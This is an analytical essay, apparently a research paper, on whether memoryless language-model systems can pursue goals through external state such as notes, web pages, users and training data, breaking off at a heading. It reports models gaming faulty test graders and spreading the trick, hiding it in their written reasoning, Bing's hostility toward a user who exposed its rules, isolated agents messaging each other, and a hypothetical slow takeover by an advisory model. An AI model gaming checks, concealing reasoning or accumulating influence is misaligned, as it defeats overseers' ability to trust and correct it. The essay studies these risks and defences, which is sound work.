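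Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how an observer describes it. The boundary of a person using a stick can include the stick or leave it out. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall falls, but the motion came from the ball and its operator. Where a formal analysis locates the source of an action depends on which causes it includes. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may count as adapting, while another may say that it never adapts because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

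Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or offer a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues make the compatible but narrower point that the results of their own methods depend on which variables the investigator includes. The general claim seems correct, but Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is too strong when someone has a particular question in mind. Anyone asking whether a system could resist shutdown has good reason to include the off switch among the outcomes and to draw the boundary around everything that is running, including the scaffold, since a developer who drew it around the network alone would be answering a different question.

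### Five systems compared

The table applies the definitions to five systems. Most of the verdicts on the three pillars for the last four systems come from Bengio and colleagues. The causal verdicts on the thermostat and on trained policies such as the chess network come from Kenton and colleagues. The other entries come from applying each definition as written.

| System | Expected utility | Intentional stance | Three pillars | Causal test | MEG |
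|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fits a preference for 20 degrees | Adds little | Almost no intelligence | No; yes with its designers | High for room temperature |
| Chess engine (a network trained to win) | Fits roughly | Useful | Has a goal, but can only play chess | No; yes with its training | High for winning |
| Classifier trained on log likelihood | Fits for its own score | Adds little | No goal | No; with its training, only for its score | Zero for anything it cannot affect |
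| Language model trained only on text | Fits for its own score | Useful for the writer it imitates | No goal | No; with its training, only for its score | Uninformative for its own text |
| The same model in a scaffold | Fits roughly | Useful | All three | Yes, if it learns of the change | High if it reliably gets the task done |

Whether a chess engine passes the causal test depends on how it works internally. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, a frozen network would keep giving checkmate. A program that searches ahead using rules given to it as input would play differently once it received the new ones. The two programs could have played identical moves under the old rules, so their opponents would have had no reason to call only one of them an agent.

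Whether the classifier counts as an agent depends on which effects its training responds to. Training produces a different classifier if developers change the scoring rule, as in the tumour example, but the same one if doctors change what they do with its reports and the training data stay the same. The classifier and its training therefore form an agent with respect to the score, but not with respect to patients. The same is true of a language model trained on a fixed collection of text. This would no longer hold if the effects of the outputs influenced the training data.

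The intentional stance is also most confusing when applied to language models. Asking what the writer wants helps a great deal in predicting how a model will continue an angry letter to a landlord. But that goal belongs to the writer in the text, and the next prompt may be a letter from the landlord, who wants something else. Bengio and colleagues explain the effect of a scaffold similarly. The software puts a goal into the model's input at every step, and the output is roughly what a person with that goal would have written. If the input also states that the "delete" command now only moves files to an archive, a capable model given the goal of freeing up space will look for another command. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they change what they do when someone tells them about new consequences. By that standard the model in a scaffold should count too, although a strict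 observer could say that its policy has not adapted, since its weights have not changed.

Of these definitions, only the one from Bengio and colleagues requires memory. They include memory in intelligence and say that a goal needs persistent state. The decision-theory definition mentions beliefs but not where a system keeps them, and neither Dennett's rule nor Abel and colleagues' four conditions mention memory. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires that information about a change can reach the agent, which could happen through memory of past trials or a sentence in the current input. MEG uses whatever information the system has when it decides, so a memoryless policy, which responds only to the current situation, can get the maximum score.

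### Do language model agents fail the test of identity?

Another argument against calling language models with scaffolds agents is that they don't last long enough, or hold together well enough, to be one thing. Perrier and Bennett think a system must meet four conditions before the usual criteria of agency can apply. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings and from other agents. The agent must stay the same agent during a run, and also from one run to the next. Its actions and the descriptions of it must not contradict each other.

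Perrier and Bennett argue that language model agents struggle with all four. They attribute this to the model's statelessness, its partly random outputs, its sensitivity to small changes of wording, and the fact that it receives all information about its surroundings as text. They think a scaffold's stored notes do not solve the problem, because the model may later contradict them. Two agents can also share one model and some of the same notes, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one. Perrier and Bennett think the problem is inherent, because the flexibility that makes these models useful also makes them unstable.

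Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too. They reply that a person persists however others describe them, and that a company persists because legal practice is reliable. But the company is an awkward example for them because its identity depends on registers, contracts and institutions, so records outside an agent can evidently help hold it together. A scaffold's files do a similar job less reliably, so the difference between the two is one of degree. Perrier and Bennett say that how far these problems undermine agency is largely an empirical question.

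They conclude that such agents are unreliable, and they want developers to measure the stability of an agent's identity before, during and after deployment. They do not conclude that the agents are safe, although someone could use their argument to claim that if no single agent lasts, none can carry out a long plan against people.

An agent's inconsistency during a run offers some protection. Suppose an agent keeps to its plan at each step with probability 0.99, and a single lapse makes the plan fail. A 100-step plan then succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and at 0.9 per step it almost never does. But agents can often recover from lapses. If the scaffold checks each step and allows three independent attempts, an agent that fails one attempt in ten will fail only one step in a thousand, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Developers have good reason to add such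 checks, since harmless long tasks need them too. Inconsistency also offers little protection against harms that take only one step, such as deleting a database.

The other conditions do less to limit harm. If ten copies of a model share a set of notes and one of them wipes a hospital's records, the records are gone even if investigators disagree about whether one agent or ten did it. An agent is also harder to shut down when nobody can tell where it ends. A new copy that shares only its weights and a file of instructions with the last one might not count as the same agent, but it could still complete the task the last one started.

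Inconsistency can make a system more dangerous because it also affects safeguards. Perrier and Bennett list jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's restrictions, as one result of sensitivity to wording. Inconsistency might derail a harmful plan, but it also makes earlier safety tests a less reliable guide to what the agent will do now.

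## Whether pursuing a goal requires memory

One premise of the argument from memory is that a goal lasts from one step to the next only if the system carries state between them. Bengio and colleagues similarly claim that a goal-directed system needs "a persistent state to keep track of" what it has chosen to value.

"Persistent state" could mean the weights. A chess network trained to favour moves that lead to a win keeps the same weights throughout a game. Something has to make it favour winning on every move, so the claim is plausible on this reading. But every trained network has fixed weights, including the classifier that Bengio and colleagues offer as an example of a system without goals, and the Scientist AI would have them too. A developer therefore could not use the absence of this kind of state as a safety measure.

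Persistent internal state could also mean memory, which the system carries from step to step and which depends on what has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues use this meaning in their design rule for the Scientist AI. They say that an agent typically has an internal state that stores its goals and its situation and changes as new observations arrive, and that the Scientist AI should have no such state. Each query goes to a "fresh instance", and any recurrent mechanism for reading a long query is reset before the next one. The rule removes memory between queries but does not change the weights, so it removes a goal only if the goal depended on that memory.

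One of their own examples suggests that pursuing a goal doesn't require memory. They call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and a network that chooses each move from the current board alone can have that preference. The later paper from the same project, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, defines its predictor as stateless but does not treat this as enough to make it safe. It analyses the danger that a predictor underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. A stateless predictor could do this, because the same weights produce every answer. The paper argues instead that predictors that behave this way are rare and that nothing in training favours them.

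### When the current observation is enough

The mathematics of decisions made in sequence shows when memory is unnecessary. A Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a payoff *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that situation *s*′ comes next. (The field calls the situations "states", but they are conditions of the environment and not something the system retains.) The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current situation and action. Payoffs count for less the later they come, with each step of delay multiplying them by a number γ below 1. The best total that any policy can expect from situation *s* is

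*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ].

This formula does not depend on how the system reached *s*. If two histories lead to the same situation, the same futures can follow with the same probabilities, so an action that is best after one history is also best after the other. A policy can therefore assign one best action to each situation, regardless of the past. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) states the general theorem that every Markov decision process with finitely many situations and actions has an optimal policy that is memoryless and involves no randomness.

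A policy without memory can give up a payoff now for a larger one later. Suppose a robot in a hallway can either pick up 1 point and stop, or walk to the cellar, which earns no points, and pick up 10 points there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking to the cellar is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to walk to the cellar when in the hallway and pick up the points when in the cellar. If someone carries the robot back to the hallway, it sets off for the cellar again. An observer would probably say that the robot had a plan and stuck to it, although it remembers nothing and has only two rules.

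The theorem shows that, in these problems, no system with memory can do better than the best one without it. It doesn't show that training will find the best policy, and memory may still save a system from repeating long calculations.

### A chess network that receives only the position

Chess comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on positions from 10 million online games. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches ahead, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, ordinary software has the network score every legal move in the current position and picks the move with the highest score, without searching ahead.

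The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. It chose each of those moves without a record of the earlier ones. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models and chess, still uses this network as its example of grandmaster play without search.

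The lack of memory caused two problems. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input leaves out earlier positions, though it includes a few facts about the past that the rules require, such as the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Ruoss and colleagues added code that scores a move as a draw if it would complete a third repetition. The network still could not plan to avoid being forced into a draw by repetition.

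A perfect player in a winning position would not need this help. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that a side with a winning position can always win without repeating any position, so the repetition rules never change which positions are winning. The strategy in the proof gives one move for each position, regardless of the move count, so the winner needs to know only the position. The network has trouble with repetition because it plays imperfectly.

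The other problem was that the network sometimes failed to make steady progress toward checkmate when it was far ahead. In one game, it could have forced checkmate in three moves but began a line that took five. It might then have switched to yet another winning line, because it had no record of having started this one. Ruoss and colleagues point to the missing record, but also to the scoring in their training data, which gave every forced checkmate 100 percent, however far off it was. If a checkmate in three had scored higher than one in five, the scores would have favored moves that brought checkmate closer, and the network would not have needed to remember a plan. The factor γ has the same effect in the theorem, since it makes an early payoff worth more than a late one.

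Ruoss and colleagues fixed the wandering by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning. This extra code probably contributed to the rating of 2895. Human opponents who resigned in lost positions may have contributed too, since bots do not resign, and the rating against bots was only 2299. Neither point much affects the main result, which is that a system without memory played long games well. Its lack of memory did so little harm that a few lines of code and occasional help from Stockfish could make up for it.

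### When the current observation hides something

The theorem fails when two situations look alike but call for different actions. Singh and colleagues show how much reward an agent can lose this way with a small example, which can be pictured as a machine with two buttons and a switch the player can't see. In one position of the switch, button A earns 1 point and flips the switch, while button B loses 1 point and leaves the switch alone. In the other position, the buttons swap roles. With γ at 0.9, the totals over an endless game are as follows.

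| Player | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Sees the switch and presses the right button | 10 |
| Always presses the same button | −8 at best |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0 on average |
| Alternates between A and B | 8 at worst |

A player who always presses A wins at most once, then loses a point on every later turn. A player who tosses a coin does better because they never get stuck. Alternating works better than either, but it requires one bit of memory to record which button comes next. A player who can see a clock would not need that bit, because they could press A on even minutes and B on odd ones. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 would multiply the gaps between these totals by 1,000, so there is no general limit on how many points a player can lose for lack of one bit.

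Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result concerns the worst cases, and the problem has often been easier in practice. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, treat policies that choose partly at random as an alternative to keeping a running estimate of the hidden situation, since such an estimate is known to take a lot of computation.

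### The junction and the lamp

A coin toss helps in the button example, but some tasks require a record of what the agent saw earlier. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor, and a prize lies to the left or right of a junction at the other end, with equal probability. A sign at the start points toward the prize, but the robot can't see the sign from the junction, which looks the same in both cases.

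A memoryless policy can only go left at the junction with some fixed probability *p*. It finds the prize with probability

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½,

so every choice of *p* does equally well. Greater intelligence would not help, because the robot's input at the junction contains no information about the sign. The proof about hangman turns on the same fact, that a system must treat identical inputs alike. With one bit of memory, the robot can record the direction of the sign and find the prize every time.

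Now put a lamp in the corridor that the robot can switch from the start and see from the junction. A memoryless policy with four rules also succeeds every time:

- If the sign points left, switch the lamp on.
- If the sign points right, switch the lamp off.
- At the junction, if the lamp is on, go left.
- At the junction, if the lamp is off, go right.

Each rule uses only what the robot can see at that moment. The robot alone still has one state, but the robot and lamp together have two, and the lamp stores the bit that the robot lacks. If someone flips the lamp with probability *e* while the robot is in the corridor, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *e*, so a fairly unreliable lamp is still much better than none. The robot does not need a lamp if the corridor is wide enough for it to walk along the left wall when the sign points left and along the right wall otherwise. It can then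 use its position to decide which way to turn.

The lamp records only the direction the sign gave. The policy, which stays the same throughout, makes the robot go after the prize and makes "on" mean left. The two meanings of "persistent state" therefore have to be kept apart. The robot needs fixed rules to have a goal at all, but it needs a record of the sign only because of how this corridor is built.

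### Learning to use external memory

In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give a memoryless policy some bits outside itself, which it receives with each observation and can set or clear as part of its actions. They compare this to tying a string around a finger, or leaving a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work. With enough bits, they say, the best memoryless policy and its bits together behave optimally, even when each observation hides part of the situation.

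They state this without proof, but the reason is simple. At each step, any system with internal memory uses an observation *o* and its memory contents *m* to choose an action *a* and new contents *m*′. If the memory is moved outside the system, a memoryless policy can take *o* and *m* as input and output *a* and *m*′, so it makes exactly the same choices. If the original memory had *N* possible contents, log₂ *N* external bits are enough. The result depends on the policy being able to read and write the bits reliably, and some problems would require an unlimited number of them.

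Writing to memory can also take time. A designer can make each change to a bit a separate action, which takes a step, or let the system write to all the bits while it does something else. The second option doubles the number of possible actions for each bit, so ten bits multiply it by 1,024. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions.

Researchers tested whether a system could learn by trial and error to use one bit of external memory. In one task, a cart has to travel along five locations to collect a load and then bring it back, but it can't observe whether it is loaded, so in the middle of the track it can't tell which way to go. The researchers provided actions to set and clear the bit but didn't give the bit a meaning. Over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, two learning methods usually found the best solution, which took nine steps. When the researchers added a second loading place that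 carried a penalty, one method still came close to the best solution but the other did not. So a system can learn to use external memory, at least for one bit in a very small world, though success may depend on the learning method.

In that experiment, the designers had built the bit to serve as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) studied traces that nobody had provided as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who folds down the corner of a page and later sees the fold knows that the page was once flat. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped without losing information about what the system will observe next.

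One set of experiments used a grid of 13 by 13 cells, where a learning system received an image of the nine cells around it and a reward only for reaching a goal. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, a learner with 16 weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. In another version, the learner left a trail that gradually faded. A learner with a trail and 256 weights per action did at least as well as a larger learner without a trail. The reward did not depend on the trail, so the learners came to benefit from it without any instruction to do so.

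These results provide little evidence about how well a trail can replace a record of past events. Martin and colleagues measure memory by the number of weights a system can learn, and the trail reduced the amount the system had to learn. Each cell in their grid had its own faint pattern, so a learner could in principle tell where it was from the current image, unlike at the junction, where no number of weights would help. The systems also kept learning as they went, so their changing weights carried state from one step to the next.

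### Which tasks a lack of memory limits

A lack of memory limits a system when it needs a fact from an earlier input that it can't work out from the current one. The junction without a lamp is an example. Chess mostly doesn't require memory, because the board shows nearly everything that matters. Many tasks are in between, such as tidying a room, where the mess shows what remains to be done but not where the owner said the books should go.

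A goal that training has fixed in a system's weights is present at every step, so the system can pursue it without memory. A goal that the system picks up in use has to be in its input or stored in memory. If one user persuades a stateless model to sabotage other people's work, that goal is gone when the next user's query arrives, unless something in the new input brings it back. Removing memory between queries therefore protects against goals acquired in use, but offers very little protection against goals acquired in training.

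The best defence of the memory criterion is that most real tasks are partly observed. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a great many real-world decision problems have hidden state. A system trying to escape human control would need to know whom it had already contacted, what it had told them and whether anyone had become suspicious. Fixed weights don't contain this information, and a short factual question may not reveal it either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might try to work out its situation from the wording of a query. They suggest not mentioning the AI in the query or, where that isn't possible, stipulating that the AI is disconnected from the world. If designers can keep the input that narrow, the lack of memory is a serious handicap for such an agent.

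This reply is right about competence, but it doesn't show that the system has no goal. The robot at the unlit junction still heads for the prize and still gets it half the time. If it needed only one success in ten independent attempts, it would fail about one time in a thousand. The handicap affects useful work as much as harmful plans. A coding assistant that can't tell which files it has already changed is not much use on a large project, so its developers have a strong reason to include a record of those changes in its input.

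## How a system without memory can act over time

A robot without memory can find a prize if it leaves a lamp on or off and checks the lamp later. Language models can do much the same with text, and people often save the text for unrelated reasons. *LCO* (2026), a paper on making language model agents safer, describes the loop with three formulas. A model *M* receives a fixed instruction *u* and the current observation *w*ₜ, and produces an action. The action changes the surroundings *s*, and the changed surroundings determine the next observation:

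*a*ₜ = *M*(*u*, *w*ₜ), *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), *w*ₜ₊₁ = *O*(*s*ₜ₊₁).

The first formula does not refer to the past, but the model's tenth action can still depend on its first if the first action left a trace in the surroundings and the tenth observation includes that trace. Such a trace is external state, and language model systems have four main channels for it.

| Channel | What it holds | Where it stays | How it returns |
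|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and notes | Conversations, summaries, code and plans | Files that the scaffold or a user keeps | The scaffold or user adds it to a later input |
| Web pages | Text the system produced, or text about it | Public websites | A search finds it |
| Users | Advice, opinions and the results of decisions | People's memories, documents and circumstances | Users mention it, or ask about a situation it created |
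| Training data | Outputs, and text by people whom the outputs influenced | Developers' collections of text and ratings | Training changes the weights of a later model |

### Transcripts, notes and shared files

A user can continue a long task by opening a new session and pasting in the output of the last one. The new session can even use a different model. A defender of stateless systems in a 2023 forum exchange pointed out that a chat service could switch between two models at every token, because the text contains everything the next model needs. A written goal can therefore outlast the model that wrote it. If a file of notes includes an instruction to keep a supplier's name out of all reports, any model that reads the file and follows instructions will omit the name.

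Stored text can also change how a model behaves when nobody has written down a new goal. Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In-context reward hacking happens when a model pursues an objective over repeated rounds and causes harmful side effects as it gets better at it. The paper defines a model as having hacked its objective if helpfulness is higher and safety is lower in the record after a later round than in the record after the first.

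Suppose a scaffold asks a model for a fundraising email, sends it, and includes the email and the sum it raised in the next request. After ten rounds, the emails might raise twice as much and make claims the charity can't support. The model's weights haven't changed, but its input now includes a record in which exaggerated emails raised more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers often call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning.

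*COBALT* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote programs and received feedback from tests, some of which were wrong. The models could change their code but not the tests. Even the latest models still produced a considerable number of programs that fitted the wrong feedback and departed from the task's requirements. Adding flawed tests to the training data only partly reduced this behavior.

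Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether reward hacking can pass from one model to another. They used rewards to train small open-weight models on programming problems whose automatic grader could be fooled. The models learned to submit code that made the grader report a pass without solving the problem. The researchers then showed such submissions, taken from other problems, to fourteen models without this training. After seeing ten examples from one of the sources, Claude Opus 4.7 fooled the grader in 84.9 percent of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent.

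The trick could also persist after its source had left. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each coder saw only submissions that had passed from the coder before it. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions generally displaced the fakes. On hard problems, however, the fakes persisted in several chains, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro they became more common. Later coders in those chains also justified the fake programs more often and more persuasively.

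Hu and colleagues work out when fakes spread. Let *x* be the small fraction of passing submissions that are fake, and let each coder see *k* of them. The chance that a coder sees a fake is then about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that a coder who sees one fake submits another, and *u* the probability that a coder who sees none solves the problem honestly. In the next round, the fraction of fakes is about

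*x*′ = (*k*θ/*u*) × *x*.

With *k* = 5, θ = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4, the fraction grows by a quarter each round. If the problems are easier and *u* is 0.8, it shrinks by more than a third each round. The trick can spread without any coder in the chain planning to spread it or remembering earlier rounds, because the shared files store it and the grader's mistakes keep it in circulation.

### Search results and the Bing case

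In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the chatbot to reveal an internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like a list of rules from its programmers. One of the rules was not to disclose the codename. He posted a screenshot on Twitter.

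Five days later, von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him. The chatbot correctly listed some of his public personal details, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and objected to his attempts to expose its secrets. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, which carries Washington Post reporting, quotes a similar reply calling him a threat to Bing's security and privacy.

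Other reports from that month support the explanation that Bing found out about him by searching. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's behaviour, describes Bing searching users' Twitter feeds and threatening them when it found posts about their attempts to probe it. Bing also showed hostility in conversations with people other than von Hagen. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports that the technology writer Ben Thompson got Bing to vow revenge on a German student who had uncovered some of its instructions, but Thompson may have brought up the student himself.

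The Associated Press's experience with Bing fits a chatbot without memory of past sessions. In a long conversation, Bing complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, according to the agency's account, carried by NBC DFW. It also compared the reporter to Hitler, according to Newser's *Microsoft*. When the agency later sought a comment, Bing replied that it did not recall having a conversation with the Associated Press. This reply is consistent with how the service worked, but it is weak evidence, since a chatbot could produce the same sentence with or without that memory.

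Von Hagen's post contained the fact that he had published Bing's rules, but no hostility towards him. Bing's instructions included a demand for secrecy in every session, and it had presumably been trained on many stories in which someone turns on a person who exposes them. Bing could therefore produce a hostile reply in any session where it retrieved the post. Even if Microsoft had deleted every record of the first conversation, Bing could still have found the post on Twitter.

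The case is a weaker example of a system pursuing a plan. Bing did not write the post or choose to preserve it, and it looked von Hagen up because he asked about himself. It could only send him text, and he told Time that he did not feel at risk of revenge at that point because its capabilities were limited. If Bing had been able to send emails or cancel bookings, the same search result could have led to more harm than a rude answer.

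A similar loop later ran between two versions of a chatbot. In July 2025, xAI deleted posts in which its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The posts had appeared a day before the company planned to release Grok 4, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about the MechaHitler name. The public's reaction to the posts had stayed online after xAI deleted them. xAI responded by changing Grok 4's prompts.

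False claims can pass between different companies' systems in the same way. Willison (2023) described how Bing came to tell users that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Someone had joked about a shutdown in an online comment. When a user asked Bard about its future, Bard cited the comment. The user tweeted the answer, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing cited the article.

### Users and later training data

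Users carry information between sessions even when they never paste in old text. Someone might ask for a business plan in January, take out the loan it recommends, and return in June to ask how to repay it. The June session has no record of the January one, but it starts from a situation that the earlier answer helped create, and the user would still owe the money even if a developer had deleted the January transcript.

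Users' opinions can reach later models too, because developers train new models on recent text and on people's ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as a loop between one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and combines them with the adviser's estimate, and the adviser learns from the users' estimates. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, so they count their own evidence more than once.

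Suppose the adviser discounts each user's confidence by a factor λ₁, and each user discounts the adviser's by λ₂. A trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is greater than 1, old opinions gain weight exponentially while new measurements add weight only at a steady rate. Early errors then persist, and the group has zero probability of settling on the true value. With 100 users, the number is 0.81 when both factors are 0.09, and the group finds the truth, but it rises to 1.21 when both are 0.11, and the group gets stuck. Qiu and colleagues note that a large number of users doesn't guarantee this result, because people tend to trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger crowd and because fact-checking counteracts the loop.

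The adviser in this model has no goal of spreading any particular belief. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using 100 copies of a small language model to play people, who consulted an adviser that got its views from the group. Opinions on all four contested topics ended up clustered near one extreme. This is only modest evidence about people, because language models played every part.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from 167,062 users of a site that offered access to ChatGPT, with mixed results. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the messages turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model. But over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only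 two of the drops were statistically significant. They say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

Training may also pass on traits that a reader would not notice in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued lists of numbers. The researchers then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats as well, with replies such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and in a smaller open-weight one. Researchers dispute how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. If that is right, ordinary training on web text may not transmit traits this way.

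### Copies that act alike

Copies of a model can also coordinate without exchanging messages. They have the same weights, so they tend to respond alike to similar situations. If a model asked for a secret word picks "planet" with probability 0.8, two copies in separate conversations will both pick it 64 percent of the time. Two people who each chose at random from a hundred words would match 1 percent of the time. A capable model could exploit this by working out what it would do in another copy's place.

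Small biases add up for the same reason. Suppose a model has to recommend one of two equally good accounting programs and picks the first 51 percent of the time. Over a million independent recommendations, chance would typically shift the first program's total by about 500, while the bias would shift it by 10,000. One customer would need roughly 10,000 answers to tell the bias from chance. Human advisers are biased too, but they don't all favor the same program, so their biases would partly cancel out.

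Identical copies are bad at dividing up work. If ten of them receive the same instruction to search one of ten rooms, they may all go to the same room. If they choose at random, they will cover about six and a half rooms on average. The copies also can't respond to something that only another copy has seen. If one finds its room locked, the others won't know to bring a key. Shared weights are enough for copies to keep working toward the same end, but a plan that has to adapt also needs one of the channels.

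### A helpful adviser over ten years

The 2023 forum exchange includes a scenario in which a steady push of this kind is enough. The defender of stateless systems had argued that a model that forgets everything when a session closes does not exist as an entity for ten days, let alone ten years, and so cannot pursue anything over that time. A critic replied by imagining a future ChatGPT that performs every task at the high end of human ability but still has no memory between sessions and no hidden plan. Its training has made it want to be helpful and to benefit society, as it understands those things.

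In the critic's scenario, people describe their problems to ChatGPT, and it often advises them, correctly, to use ChatGPT more in their work. When OpenAI staff ask about company strategy, it recommends improving the product and buying more computing power, because it judges that ChatGPT does people good. When other institutions ask for advice, it sees measures that would give ChatGPT more influence as beneficial for the same reason. ChatGPT doesn't have to recognise the product as itself in any of these sessions, because general knowledge of the product leads to the same advice. After ten years, the critic argued, ChatGPT would have taken over the world in a practical sense, and OpenAI would have the money, data and plans to build a far more capable successor.

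The defender answered that the critic had attributed agency to the wrong thing. On this view, the companies and governments that use the system grow rich over ten years, and governments that refuse to use it may lose their independence to rivals that do, but there is no "it" that gains power. The critic thought this was a matter of wording, since both descriptions predict the same events.

The critic seems right about the prediction, but who could stop the process depends on who the agents are. If the users are the agents, they can ignore the advice or ask someone else. A board that voted to cap spending on computing would meet no resistance from closed sessions, but next week's sessions would probably recommend lifting the cap, and the board would have to keep rejecting that advice.

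The defender also argued that a system seeks power only when it has a running total to increase, such as money earned. A model would therefore have nothing to gain if its answers did not depend on the order of the questions and its makers would replace it before any benefits arrived. But no session in the scenario acts for a later reward. Each one gives the advice that scores best by a standard fixed in its weights, and that standard happens to favour ChatGPT.

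That last step is an assumption, and I think it is the weakest part of the scenario.

A model could equally learn that good advice includes a warning against relying on one adviser. The critic also assumed that neither the system nor its designers worry much about AI safety, and granted that the outcome would be good if the system's values really matched people's.

### Restricting inputs, reading the records and mixing models

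The defender accepted that state can build up in the world around a stateless system, and proposed to contain it by splitting work among several models. In the defender's example, a model named Sydney has found old reports about itself and sabotages a building's design. A second model, Tim, checks the blueprint for structural faults. A third, Bob, runs the construction machines and halts if it can't find a safe way to build. Tim and Bob work in isolation, with reference data that never changes. If a check fails, the operators replace Sydney.

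Restricting a system to unchanging reference data prevents it from finding new information through search. Bing, for example, could not have found von Hagen's post in a database that predated it. But a search engine has to find new pages, and the critic pointed out that people want a model trained in 2023 to be useful in 2025. Restricted inputs therefore suit a checker like Tim better than a general assistant. Isolation can also fail. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

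The defender also wanted humans to be able to read all the context that passes between sessions. An inspector can then look for a grudge or a hidden instruction, which is much harder to find in a list of internal numbers. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that inspection helps a good deal. Separate models acting as reviewers blocked most of the fake programs. They also rejected some genuine ones, and most reviewers let more fakes through when they could see that the grader had reported a pass. Readable text can also leave out what matters. When the models that had learned the trick wrote out their reasoning, two hid or disguised the trick in about 30 percent of cases, and the other two did so nearly every time.

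The defender took from Drexler the idea of using models of different origin, which is meant to stop copies from sharing a bias. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of faults will both miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but the second checker adds nothing if they miss the same faults. Hu and colleagues found some support for mixing models. When a model combined several coders' work into a final program, it almost never delivered a fake if an untrained coder's solution had also passed. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick from examples alone, but after receiving feedback on its failures, it did so in up to about 30 percent of the tasks it had first failed.

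Different weights give less protection against shared errors when the models read the same material. Bing and Bard came from different companies and still repeated the same false story, because each had found a version of it on the web. Tim can be a useful check on Sydney only if the operators train Tim separately and keep it away from the pages that misled Sydney.

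## How training on text can produce goal-directed behaviour

Notes, web pages and shared weights can preserve a goal, but the goal must first come from somewhere. The argument from agency rests on the assumption that neither training nor use supplies one. Ordinary language models can develop goal-directed behaviour in three ways, which differ in where the goal comes from and where the system holds it.

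| Route | Where the goal comes from | What holds it in use |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A writer or character whose text the model continues | The context |
| Learned optimisation | A search procedure that training happens to produce | The weights |
| Training by reward | Scores that favour outputs with certain effects | The weights |

### Imitating people who want something

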